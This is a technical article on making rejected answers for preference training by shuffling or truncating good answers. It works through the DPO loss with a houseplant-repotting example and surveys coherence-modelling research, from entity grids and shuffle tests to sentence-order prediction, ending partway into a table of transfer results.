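# Shuffled and truncated text as rejected answers for teaching coherence and completeness

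## Coherence, completeness and how a preference pair trains a model

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Usually people mark the pairs by reading both answers and picking the better one, which is slow and costs money. A cheaper way to get a rejected answer is to damage a good answer by rule, for instance by reordering its sentences or cutting off its end. The intact text is then the chosen answer, and the damaged copy is the *negative*, the text that the model learns to rank lower.

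Take the prompt "How do I repot a houseplant?" and this answer:

> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Set it in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil. Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom.

A *shuffled negative* keeps every word and changes the order of the sentences:

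> Set it in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil. Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers.

A *truncated negative* stops early:

> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers.

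Someone following the shuffled copy would fill the new pot before choosing it, and someone following the truncated copy would be left holding a plant with bare roots. By pairing the intact answer with the shuffled one, a builder hopes to teach the model that each sentence should build on what came before. The pair with the truncated answer is meant to teach it to keep going until it has answered the question. How to make the pairs is much clearer than whether they teach either of these things.

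### Order and coverage are separate properties

A text is coherent when its sentences follow from and connect to one another. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, describe coherence as what makes a well-written text easier to follow than sentences strung together at random. They model two sources of it: the people and things that a text keeps referring to, and the discourse relations, such as reason or result, that link one sentence to the next. In their example, a man named John cannot get to the airport because of a strike. If the last sentence said "Maria" instead of "John", the logic might still hold, but the reader would no longer know who the text is about.

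The repotting answer has both kinds of link. "The plant" in the second sentence becomes "it" in the third and fourth, and "Then" and "Finally" mark the order in time. The shuffled copy opens with an "it" that refers to nothing, and "Then" comes after "Finally".

Graders often mean more by coherence than correct order. Under the scoring instructions in *HumaniBench* (2025), a test suite for models that handle images and text, an answer loses points for information out of order, internal contradictions and broken sentences. A shuffled copy of a good answer has only the first of these faults, since its sentences are intact and don't contradict each other. So a model that learned everything it could from shuffled negatives would still have learned only part of what a grader calls coherence.

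An answer is complete if it contains everything the prompt calls for. *LongCrafter* (2026), a method for generating training data about long documents, uses a rubric that scores completeness from 0 to 4, based on whether the response covers every sub-question, constraint and required item. Completeness therefore depends on the prompt much more than correct sentence order does. If the user had asked only how to get a plant out of its pot, the truncated copy would be nearly complete.

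In the running example, coherence and completeness can fail separately. The shuffled copy has all four steps but in the wrong order, while the truncated copy keeps the order but stops halfway. A single edit can also damage both properties. Removing only the second sentence, which makes an *omission negative*, leaves out a step and makes the "it" in "Set it in the new pot" seem to refer to the soil or the pot.

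People seem to care about both coherence and completeness. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million human judgments between pairs of long answers. They drew a sample of 5,074, scored the answers on nine rubrics and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Coherence and completeness got the largest positive weights. This result needs some caution because a language model produced the scores for those two rubrics, and the prompt for completeness was right only about 70% of the time on the benchmark subset they used to check it. The regression also gave relevance and grammar negative weights. The authors guess this is because those two features hardly vary within a pair, and it presumably doesn't mean that people prefer irrelevant or ungrammatical answers.

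### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of those steps. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

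$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $T$ the number of tokens. Such products get tiny very fast, so training code works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a two-token answer has probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, its probability is 0.2 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. Every term is zero or negative, so each extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

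Stopping works the same way. The vocabulary contains a special *end token*, often written EOS for "end of sequence", and the answer ends when the model produces it. At every position, the model divides probability between this token and ordinary words. After "loosen the roots with your fingers." the model might give 0.02 to the end token and most of the rest to words that could open a third sentence. If the answer ends there, its log-probability includes a term of log 0.02, or −3.91, for the end token.

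The end token's log-probability normally counts in preference training. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check whether an action on a phone screen succeeded, sums log-probabilities over all response tokens, including the end token, and leaves out the prompt and padding. For a truncated negative, it matters a lot whether the builder put an end token after the cut. If so, the rejected text includes stopping after step two. Otherwise the text breaks off there, and the loss has no term for stopping.

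If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the intact repotting answer and its shuffled copy each have 60 tokens, including the end token. The truncated copy has 35.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked by hand

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a widely used method for training on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score. The DPO loss is

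$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("l" for losing). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the underlying objective keeps the trained model close to the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

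The *log-ratio* $\rho(y)$ of an answer $y$ is its log-probability under the trained model, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, minus its log-probability under the reference model, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss in two steps. They first show that when a model is the best one for a given reward, under a penalty for drifting from the reference, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels and leaves the margin inside $\sigma$.

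Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for the repotting pair, the reference model gives the intact answer a log-probability of −60 and the shuffled copy −75 (these numbers are invented). Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the trained model initially gives the same two values. Both log-ratios are therefore zero, the margin is zero, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69.

After some training the values might be −58 and −78. The log-ratio is then +2 for the intact answer and −3 for the shuffled copy. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

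The gradient, which is the direction and size of each update, raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It multiplies both changes by the same weight, which is $\sigma$ of the negative margin. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) writes this weight as a separate function. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5. At a margin of 4 it would be about 0.02, and the pair would have almost no further effect.

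*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the reward implied by the log-ratio is zero for the starting model by definition, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Strictly, this applies only to the first update, because the model has already changed by the time it reaches later pairs. The starting weight is the same even if the starting model already strongly favors the intact answer over the damaged one. A gap of 15 in log-probability means that the model finds the intact answer about three million times more likely than the shuffled one, but the pair still gets the same starting weight as a pair whose answers the model finds equally likely.

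The DPO loss can also fall while the rejected answer remains likelier than the chosen one, because DPO rewards change relative to the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives an example in which the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen from −16.1 to −15.3 and that of the rejected answer has fallen from −12.5 to −12.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.11 and the loss is 0.64, slightly lower than at the start, but the rejected answer is still about twelve times likelier than the chosen one.

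Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured how often this matters. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their alternative, SimPO, scores an answer by exactly that quantity, multiplied by a constant and without a reference model:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

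where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. They divide by length because a plain sum without a reference model brings in a length bias. With no reference to subtract, the two scores are usually unequal from the first step. In the repotting pair they would start at −1.00 and −1.25 per token, before the constant.

### Why builders damage answers by rule, and what can go wrong

In the standard DPO pipeline, developers sample two answers from the starting model and have people label which is better. Making the rejected answer by shuffling or truncating an existing one requires no annotators. Shuffling can also produce far more rejected answers than anyone would use, since four sentences have 23 orders other than the original and ten have 3,628,799.

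Perhaps the bigger attraction is that the builder knows what is wrong with the rejected answer, whereas human labels seldom come with a reason. Builders who want a named defect can also ask a strong model to write one in. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) did this for a medical model. It gave GPT-4o a good output and one of twelve error types drawn at random, among them brevity, logical flaws and partial correctness, and had it write a slightly wrong version as the rejected answer. The resulting set has 130,852 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A rule can do something similar at almost no cost, and the builder can be sure that it made the edit.

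But knowing how the rejected text was edited doesn't tell us what the model will learn from the pair. The loss compares two texts without labelling either as "out of order" or "unfinished", so the model can use any difference it detects to enlarge the margin. A *shortcut cue* is a surface feature that separates chosen from rejected texts without relying on the property the pair was supposed to teach.

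*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives an example of such a cue in synthetic pairs meant to update a model's factual knowledge. The chosen answers followed a short template, while the rejected ones were long and free-form. Plain DPO moved the model's outputs toward the template, to about 15 words, and three related losses cut them to 2 words, the bare answer. Some of the long rejected responses were correct, and training against them also made the model less likely to give reasons. The paper's own remedy made outputs longer instead, at 200 words for its best checkpoint and 382 for the last, so the cue was not easy to remove cleanly.

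When the rejected answers are truncated, they are shorter than the chosen ones in every pair, so length alone is enough to tell them apart. A model could widen the margin on every pair by favouring longer text or delaying the end token, regardless of whether the text covers the prompt. Ordinary preference data does not always have this length cue. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a human-labelled set in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone could not distinguish them.

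Shuffled negatives are safer in this respect, since both texts have the same words and the same length, but they have cues of their own. In the repotting pair, a model could distinguish the two answers just because the rejected one opens with "Set it", or because "Finally" appears before the last sentence. These are real signs of disorder, but a model that had learned only to avoid them could still put the steps of a longer answer in the wrong order. No published experiment seems to have isolated shuffled or truncated rejected answers in preference optimization and measured which of these things a model learns. The available evidence comes from the algebra of the loss and from neighbouring fields, where researchers have been training models to recognize shuffled text for much longer.

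## How to make a shuffled negative

Researchers were shuffling text to make negatives nearly two decades before DPO appeared. They wanted to train programs to judge coherence, but few texts had human coherence ratings. Shuffling avoids the need for ratings, because a random reordering of a coherent newspaper article is probably less coherent than the original.

To make a preference pair, a builder does the same with a good answer:

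1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Choose the unit to move, which can be a sentence, a block of several sentences or a paragraph.
3. Put the units in a random order.
4. Reject the new order if it equals the original or nearly does.
5. Repair numbering, connecting words and formatting that would give the shuffle away.
6. Check that the result really is worse than the original.

Splitting and permuting the text takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide how far to move the pieces, what to repair, and how to tell whether the shuffled copy is worse than the original.

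### The entity grid

In *Modeling Local Coherence*, Barzilay and Lapata (2005) took the method from research on sentence ordering and used it to train a coherence model. Their model uses an *entity grid*, a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (person or thing) in the text. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. If an entity appears twice in a sentence, the cell records the higher-ranked role, in the order S, O, X.

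This is the grid for the repotting answer, without the nouns that occur only once:

| Sentence | New pot | Old pot | Soil | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a pot… | O | X | O | – |
| 2. Then ease the plant out… | – | X | – | O |
| 3. Set it in the new pot… | X | – | X | O |
| 4. Finally, water it… | – | – | – | O |

Shuffling the text only reorders the rows. The shuffled copy from the previous section has them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so the plant column changes from "– O O O" to "O – O O". The model computes how common each type of step from one sentence to the next is within the columns. Two of the original's 12 steps go from O to O, a share of 0.17, compared with one in the shuffled copy, or 0.08. From many such pairs, a ranking algorithm learns weights for the step types that give the originals higher scores than their shuffled copies. One short answer can give mixed signals,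 though, because the shuffled copy here puts the two sentences about the new pot and soil next to each other and the original doesn't.

Barzilay and Lapata used 100 Associated Press reports on natural disasters and 100 accident reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board for training, with 20 random orderings of each report's sentences. The texts averaged 10 to 12 sentences. On new texts, the model ranked the original above a shuffled copy in 87.3% of the disaster pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A baseline that measured how similar neighbouring sentences were in meaning got 72.1% on both.

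The 2005 data contained some duplicate permutations. The longer 2008 journal version of Barzilay and Lapata's *Modeling Local Coherence* removed them, and the full model scored almost the same, with 87.2% on earthquake reports and 90.4% on accident reports. The baseline did much better than in 2005, scoring 81.0% and 87.3%, so the full model's lead on accident reports was only about three points. When the model was trained on one genre and tested on the other, its accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to how earthquake or accident reports are written.

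Barzilay and Lapata also worked out which expressions refer to the same entity before shuffling, because software for this is close to random on shuffled text. In the grid above, "it" in "Set it" therefore counts as the plant even if that sentence comes first. They concede that this gives the model information it could not get from the shuffled text alone.

They only paired an original with one of its permutations, because they couldn't know which of two permutations was better. Preference pairs made by shuffling have the same limit.

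### Sentences, blocks and windows

The sentence is the natural unit to shuffle in most answers, because moving single words would break the grammar as well as the order. Each list step, code block or table should move as a whole. A program that splits text after every full stop will also split "2.5 cm", and the rejected answer will then contain broken sentences as well as sentences in the wrong order.

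Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, studied the effect of moving larger units of text. They used the *shuffle test*, in which a model must tell a text from a copy with its sentences reordered. They first trained RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, directly on this task with *Wall Street Journal* articles. Training took under ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the model reached 97.8% accuracy, the best result at the time.

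Laban and colleagues suspected that models trained on the shuffle test had mostly learned to recognize features specific to shuffled text, not to judge coherence well. They cited *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020), which found that better shuffle accuracy does not necessarily help with tasks such as ranking generated summaries. They therefore proposed giving the test zero-shot, to models never trained on shuffled text. A language model can take the test by computing the log-probability of each text and labeling the less likely one as shuffled. GPT-2 medium, a fairly small model even then, scored 91.2% on the newspaper articles this way, against about 93% for the best earlier model trained on the task.

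They then grouped the sentences into blocks of one to five and shuffled the blocks, keeping the order inside each. They cut all texts to 20 sentences, because shuffling moves sentences further in longer texts. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for people and for GPT-2 medium:

| Block size | People, newspaper | GPT-2, newspaper | GPT-2, legal | GPT-2, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
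| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 87.4 | 95.9 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

Laban and colleagues summarize this by comparing people's accuracy on newspaper articles, which stays around 95%, with the model's average accuracy over three kinds of text, which drops from 94.5% to 77.9%. On the newspaper articles alone, the gap between people and the model at block size five is about nine points. Most of the model's decline comes from the Reddit stories, and nobody measured whether people could still spot shuffled versions of those.

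Large blocks are harder, probably because they preserve more of the original transitions between sentences. A text of 20 sentences has 19 transitions. Shuffling it in blocks of five keeps 16 of them and can change at most three. People needed about 40% more time for blocks of three to five sentences than for smaller ones. Large blocks also need long answers, since ten sentences in blocks of five can be shuffled only one way.

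In *A Unified Neural Coherence Model*, Moon, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2019) made the test harder by taking newspaper articles with more than ten sentences and shuffling only within one, two or three separate windows of three sentences. Their best model had scored 93.2% on fully shuffled articles. With three shuffled windows, the full model scored 80% to 81%, depending on its word representations, and with one window only 64% to 67%. An older model scored 88.5% on fully shuffled articles but 56.1% on single windows, not much better than guessing. *BBScore* (2023), a later coherence metric, used both kinds of shuffle and also treats full shuffles as the relatively easy case.

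Moon and colleagues tested models, not people, on these windows, so their figures don't show how many of the small reorderings a reader would mind. This uncertainty is the main difficulty in choosing a unit to shuffle. Shuffling every sentence gives a negative that is clearly worse but easy to recognize from surface cues. Shuffling blocks or windows leaves fewer cues, but more of the shuffled copies read perfectly well. Laban and colleagues recommend testing models at several block sizes, and using several when making negatives seems sensible too.

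### Orders that are too close to the original

A random shuffle reproduces the original order half the time with two sentences, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. Moon and colleagues excluded such permutations from their data. In DPO, an identical pair would waste computation but do no damage, because its two updates cancel exactly.

Near copies are more of a problem, since the "worse" answer may be just as good. One way to measure closeness is Kendall's tau, which Feng and Hirst (2012) cite in their work on ranking permuted texts. It looks at every pair of sentences and checks whether the two still stand in their original order:

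$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for the original order and −1 for the reverse. The four sentences of the repotting answer form six pairs. In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, three pairs are reversed (3 before 1, 3 before 2, and 4 before 2), so tau is 0, which is also the average for random orders. Swapping two neighbouring sentences in the original order reverses one pair and gives a tau of 0.67.

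Suppose a builder rejects every order with tau above 0.5. For four sentences, this removes the three orders that swap one pair of neighbours and leaves 20 of the 23. The swap of the first two sentences shows why that might be a good idea:

> Ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Then choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Set the plant in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil. Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom.

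Most people could repot a plant from this version. Having the new pot ready first would be a little better, but the difference is so small that the "rejected" label is doubtful.

The same cut-off would be far too strict for long texts. If a builder reverses one three-sentence window in a 12-sentence article, tau is still 0.91, so a limit of 0.5 would discard all of Moon and colleagues' single-window negatives, which were the hardest for their models. Tau is useful for catching near copies of short answers, but a builder who wants small, difficult changes in longer ones needs another way to check that each change makes the text worse.

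### Repairing the leaks

A shuffled text often contains clues to its original order. In an example by Laban and colleagues, the shuffled version of a short story about two friends in a park opens with one of them preferring tea "on the other hand", before anyone has mentioned a different drink. A model can spot this from the first sentence alone. When the same story is shuffled in blocks of three sentences, "on the other hand" stays right after the sentence about coffee, and the shuffling is hard to detect.

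The repotting answer has several leaks of this kind, and it would have more if its author had numbered the steps or added a closing remark. Each has a fairly simple repair:

| Leak | In the shuffled copy | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Step numbers | Step 3 comes before step 1 | Number the steps again after shuffling, so that "Set it in the new pot" becomes step 1 |
| "First", "Then", "Finally" | "Finally, water it" comes third and "Then ease the plant out" comes last | Leave these words in their places and move only the rest of each sentence |
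| A closing remark, such as "In conclusion, repotting is easy" | The remark lands among the steps | Keep it at the end and shuffle only what comes before it |
| An opening pronoun | The answer starts with "Set it", and "it" refers to nothing | Write "Set the plant" in both answers |

After these repairs, with "the plant" for "it" in the last sentence too, the shuffled copy is:

> Set the plant in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil. Then choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Water the plant until some drains out of the bottom. Finally, ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers.

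The connecting words are now where a reader would expect them, and every pronoun has a referent. A reader can spot the error only by noticing that the plant goes into a pot before anyone has chosen it and leaves its old pot last, which is much closer to what the pair should teach.

The builder must make the same noun changes in the chosen answer. Otherwise "it" would appear more often in chosen answers and "the plant" more often in rejected ones, which would create a new shortcut cue. With the changes in both, each answer has 62 tokens by the earlier count, including the end token. The chosen answer becomes slightly stilted, because "the plant" now appears three times. To avoid this, a builder can leave the chosen answer unchanged and keep its first sentence first in the shuffled copy too. The rejected answer then no longer opens with a pronoun that refers to nothing, but the remaining three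 sentences have only five other possible orders, and "it" may refer to the wrong thing.

Formatting can also reveal which copy was shuffled. If paragraph breaks move with the sentences they followed, the shuffled copy will tend to have oddly short and long paragraphs. Keeping the original number of sentences in each paragraph avoids this. An opening such as "Sure, here's how" should stay at the top for the same reason that a closing remark should stay at the bottom.

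The number of leaks to repair depends on the kind of text. Barzilay and Lapata's earthquake reports refer to one county in China as "the same area", "the remote region" and "the site", which all sound wrong before the county is named. Their accident reports simply repeat "the pilot", so shuffled negatives made from them could have hardly any leaks.

If repair removes every dangling pronoun and misplaced "Finally" from the pairs, the model won't learn to avoid these faults. Repairing most of the pairs and leaving the rest as they are looks like a reasonable compromise, although no experiment seems to have tested what share of repaired pairs works best.

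### Checking that the copy is worse

The easiest check is the zero-shot method described above, which uses a language model to compute the log-probability of both texts. Length and vocabulary do not distort the comparison because only the order differs.

Schäfer and Klinger (2025), in *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives*, extended this from one shuffled copy to a ranking of many. A language model had written five-sentence stories for them, each a chain of events, and they wanted to know how coherent the stories were. Five sentences have 120 possible orders. For each story they sampled 30 of these, including the original, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, compute the log-probability of each. The coherence score of a story $c$ is

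$$H(c) = 1 - \frac{r(c)}{30}$$

where $r(c)$ is the number of sampled orders that the model finds at least as likely as the original, counting the original itself. The best possible score is therefore 0.97.

In Schäfer and Klinger's comparison of three ways of writing stories, the average score was 0.75 for stories written from a single prompt, 0.77 when the model planned the story first and 0.84 when it also revised the result. At 0.75, the original ranks between seventh and eighth on average, so six or seven of the 29 shuffled orders were at least as likely. Even at 0.84, nearly four were. Some of the original stories may have been incoherent, and the model may have scored others wrongly. But some of those shuffled orders probably read just as well as the original and would have made bad negatives.

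For a short answer, a builder can score every order. If two of the other 23 orders of the repotting answer were at least as likely as the original under the model, $r$ would be 3, and the score, now computed over 24 orders, would be 0.875. The builder would drop those two orders and choose among the remaining 21.

The scoring model needs checking as well. In Laban and colleagues' zero-shot test on newspaper articles, the smallest GPT-2 model they tried was right 47.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the large one, at 73.2%, did worse than the medium one. A current model would presumably do better than these old ones, but a builder should still test it on a few hundred pairs before using it on the whole set.

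People are a better check, though not a perfect one. In the newspaper test, they picked the wrong text in 2.5% to 7% of cases. If they guessed whenever they saw no difference, about half of those guesses would have been right, so they would have seen no difference in about 5% to 14% of pairs. These figures are for newspaper articles, which have a fairly firm order.

A negative can also be too obviously bad to teach much. In *CoUDA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in the training data for a model that scores coherence. They distinguish global coherence, the overall organization of a text, from local coherence, the way each sentence follows from its neighbours. They collected 20,000 good texts, each the first two to five sentences of a news article or Wikipedia page, and shuffled the sentences in 5,000 of them to damage global coherence.

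For local coherence, they took the other 15,000 texts, removed one sentence from the middle of each, and had a language model write a replacement. They gave the model only the text before the gap or only the text after it, so that the new sentence would be fluent and on topic but fit on one side only. In the repotting answer, a replacement for the third sentence written from the first two alone might be "Rinse the roots and leave them to dry overnight." It follows well from loosening the roots, but then "Finally, water it" has no potted plant to refer to.

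Zhu and colleagues then scored these negatives with UniEval, an existing evaluation model, and removed those with a coherence score below 0.5 as too easy. This removed about 27% and left 10,889. The filter has no upper limit, so it would keep a replacement that fits perfectly, and only the restricted context guards against that. A similar filter for shuffled answers should probably have both a lower and an upper limit.

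The finished model's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human coherence ratings of summaries. Zhu and colleagues also retrained a competing model, MultiNeg, on the same sources with only shuffled negatives, and its correlation was 0.45. This suggests that generated replacements help in a way that shuffling doesn't, but the two models also had different training objectives, so the negatives may not explain the whole gap.

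### Answers whose order is free

For some answers, no amount of checking will find a good shuffled negative, because none exists. If the prompt is "How do I keep a houseplant healthy?", a good answer might be:

> Keep it away from cold drafts. Wipe the dust off its leaves. Turn the pot a little every week.

These three tips can be put in six orders, all equally good. If the builder marks any of them as rejected, the label is false, but DPO will still train the model to make that order less likely. The same is true of several examples of one rule, or a list of products with a short comment on each. Barzilay and Lapata described the general problem in 2005, writing that there is "often no single coherent rendering" of a text. The problem is worse for chat models, because many of their answers are lists rather than narrative reports like the ones Barzilay and Lapata used.

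Training texts that look like paragraphs, including chat answers, can be bullet points joined together. Zhu and colleagues used CNN articles rather than the summaries that come with them because the summaries were made this way and so were not coherent to begin with.

The simplest solution is to shuffle only where order matters, as in instructions, stories, proofs and arguments that build on earlier points. If each tip in a list runs to several sentences, a builder can leave the tips in place and shuffle the sentences within each one. Likelihood ranking also helps with prompts that are hard to classify. If an answer's original order ranks near the middle of its permutations, the order probably doesn't matter, or the scorer can't detect its effect. In either case, the answer should not be used to make a shuffled pair.

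## What models learn from telling shuffled text from the original

A model can score well on the shuffle test by learning how sentences build on one another or by learning only a few shortcut cues. To find out which it has learned, researchers usually train it on one kind of damaged text and then test it on another kind, or on faulty text that nobody damaged on purpose.

Nearly all the models in these experiments score or classify texts rather than write them, so we can only infer whether a chat model trained on preference pairs would learn the same things.

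### Topic and order

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned partly through *next-sentence prediction*. It received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original. In half the pairs, the second stretch came from a different document. Such a negative example might join the first two sentences of the repotting answer to a passage about mortgage rates, and a model can reject it based on the change of topic.

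*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaced this task with *sentence-order prediction*, in which each negative is a positive with its two stretches of text swapped. A negative made from the repotting answer would put the last two sentences before the first two. Both halves are about the same plant, so a model can't use the topic to tell the negative from the original.

They trained three versions of a small model, one on each of the two tasks and one on neither, and ran both tests on all three. Guessing would score about 50%. The last column is the average score on five language-understanding benchmarks.

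| Sentence task in training | Next-sentence test | Order test | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction was very good at that task but no better than chance at judging whether two stretches of text were in the right order. It had apparently learned only to compare their topics. Lan and colleagues think this is because topic is easier to learn than coherence, and because the model already learns much about topic from its other task, filling in hidden words.

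The transfer in the other direction is more surprising, because the order-trained model got 78.9% of the next-sentence test right even though its training included no negatives from other documents. The model could presumably detect that a stretch from the wrong document also fails to continue the first one.

This is a good reason to keep the topic constant when building preference pairs. If the rejected answer came from some other prompt, the pair would mostly teach relevance. A shuffled copy has the same topic as the original, so the model can't use relevance to tell them apart. But the table doesn't show which signs of order the model used, and an opening pronoun would often have been enough to identify the shuffled copy.

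### From shuffled news to machine-written text

Shuffled articles are only a stand-in for the bad writing that people want coherence models to catch. In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues trained five models, ranging from a version of the entity grid to the unified model by Moon and colleagues, on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles. They then tested the models on 20,680 pairs of documents, each made up of a human and a machine translation of the same text. The human translation should score higher. To check this, they had three people rank 100 samples, and the three mostly judged the human version more coherent.

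The last column of this table shows the results after retraining the models on translations, with human translations as positives and machine translations as negatives. All figures are percent correct.

| Model | Shuffled news | Translations | Translations, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Lexicalized neural grid | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
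| Transferable model | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Unified model | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

Before retraining, the models that did best on shuffled news did worst on translations. The unified model ranked the machine translation higher in more than half of the pairs.

Mohiuddin and colleagues attribute this to machine translation systems mostly working sentence by sentence, so that both versions of a document have their sentences in the same order. A model that had learned only about sentence order would have to guess between them. This makes translation a harsh test of shuffle training, but the same problem could arise with chat models, because two answers can differ in coherence even when neither has its sentences out of order.

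The results on summaries were mixed. Two people ranked 60 pairs of machine-written summaries, and the entity grid's rankings matched theirs best, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the unified model. All 60 pairs came from ten articles, so small differences between these scores mean little. On an older set of summaries made by copying sentences from news articles, the unified model scored only 0.35 and the neural entity grid 0.70.

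Retraining helped three of the five models and slightly hurt the other two. The unified model gained 34 points, which suggests that its earlier training data had limited it. However, its new negatives were all machine translations, so it may have learned to recognize machine phrasing, which would be another shortcut.

The models were also weak. In a separate test, they trained on conversations this time and had to choose the next message from 100 candidates. The best of them put the right message first 6.7% of the time on one dataset and 18% on the other. The median entry in the public challenge that supplied the data scored 14% and 55%, although on a slightly different selection of conversations. So the training task can't fully explain the poor transfer.

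### Stronger models, more negatives and harder ones

Three of the four researchers behind that study then tried to fix the problem in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021). They kept shuffled newspaper articles as training data but changed nearly everything else. They started from XLNet, a much stronger pre-trained language model, and added a layer that converts its representation of a text $D$ into a coherence score $f(D)$.

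They first trained it on pairs, with a loss that falls to zero once the original outscores the shuffled copy by a set amount. Next they compared each original $D^+$ with five shuffled copies at once, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(D^+)}}{e^{f(D^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(D_j^-) - m}}$$

where $D_j^-$ is a shuffled copy, $N$ is 5 and $m$ is a constant. With a single copy and $m = 0$, this becomes $-\log \sigma(f(D^+) - f(D^-))$. That is the DPO loss with coherence scores in place of the scaled log-ratios, so the setting is closer to preference training than it looks.

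The full version also selects hard negatives. For each article, it draws 50 shuffled copies, scores them with the current model and trains on the five rated most coherent. When Jwalapuram and colleagues trained on hard negatives with only the loss above, accuracy fluctuated during training. They attribute this to the unusually large updates that hard negatives cause. Accuracy steadied when they added a slowly changing second copy of the model, which supplies a large store of earlier negatives for comparison.

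They tested the models on shuffled news and on tasks they had not trained for. One was to pick the machine-written summary that people had rated more coherent. In the intruder tests, the damaged text contained one sentence from another document, chosen to resemble the text around it. The last test was to choose between a plausible and an implausible ending to a short story. The figures are again percentages correct:

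| Model | Shuffled news | Summaries | Intruder, CNN | Intruder, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 94.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, only the scoring layer trained | 71.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| XLNet, pairs | 98.2 | 64.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
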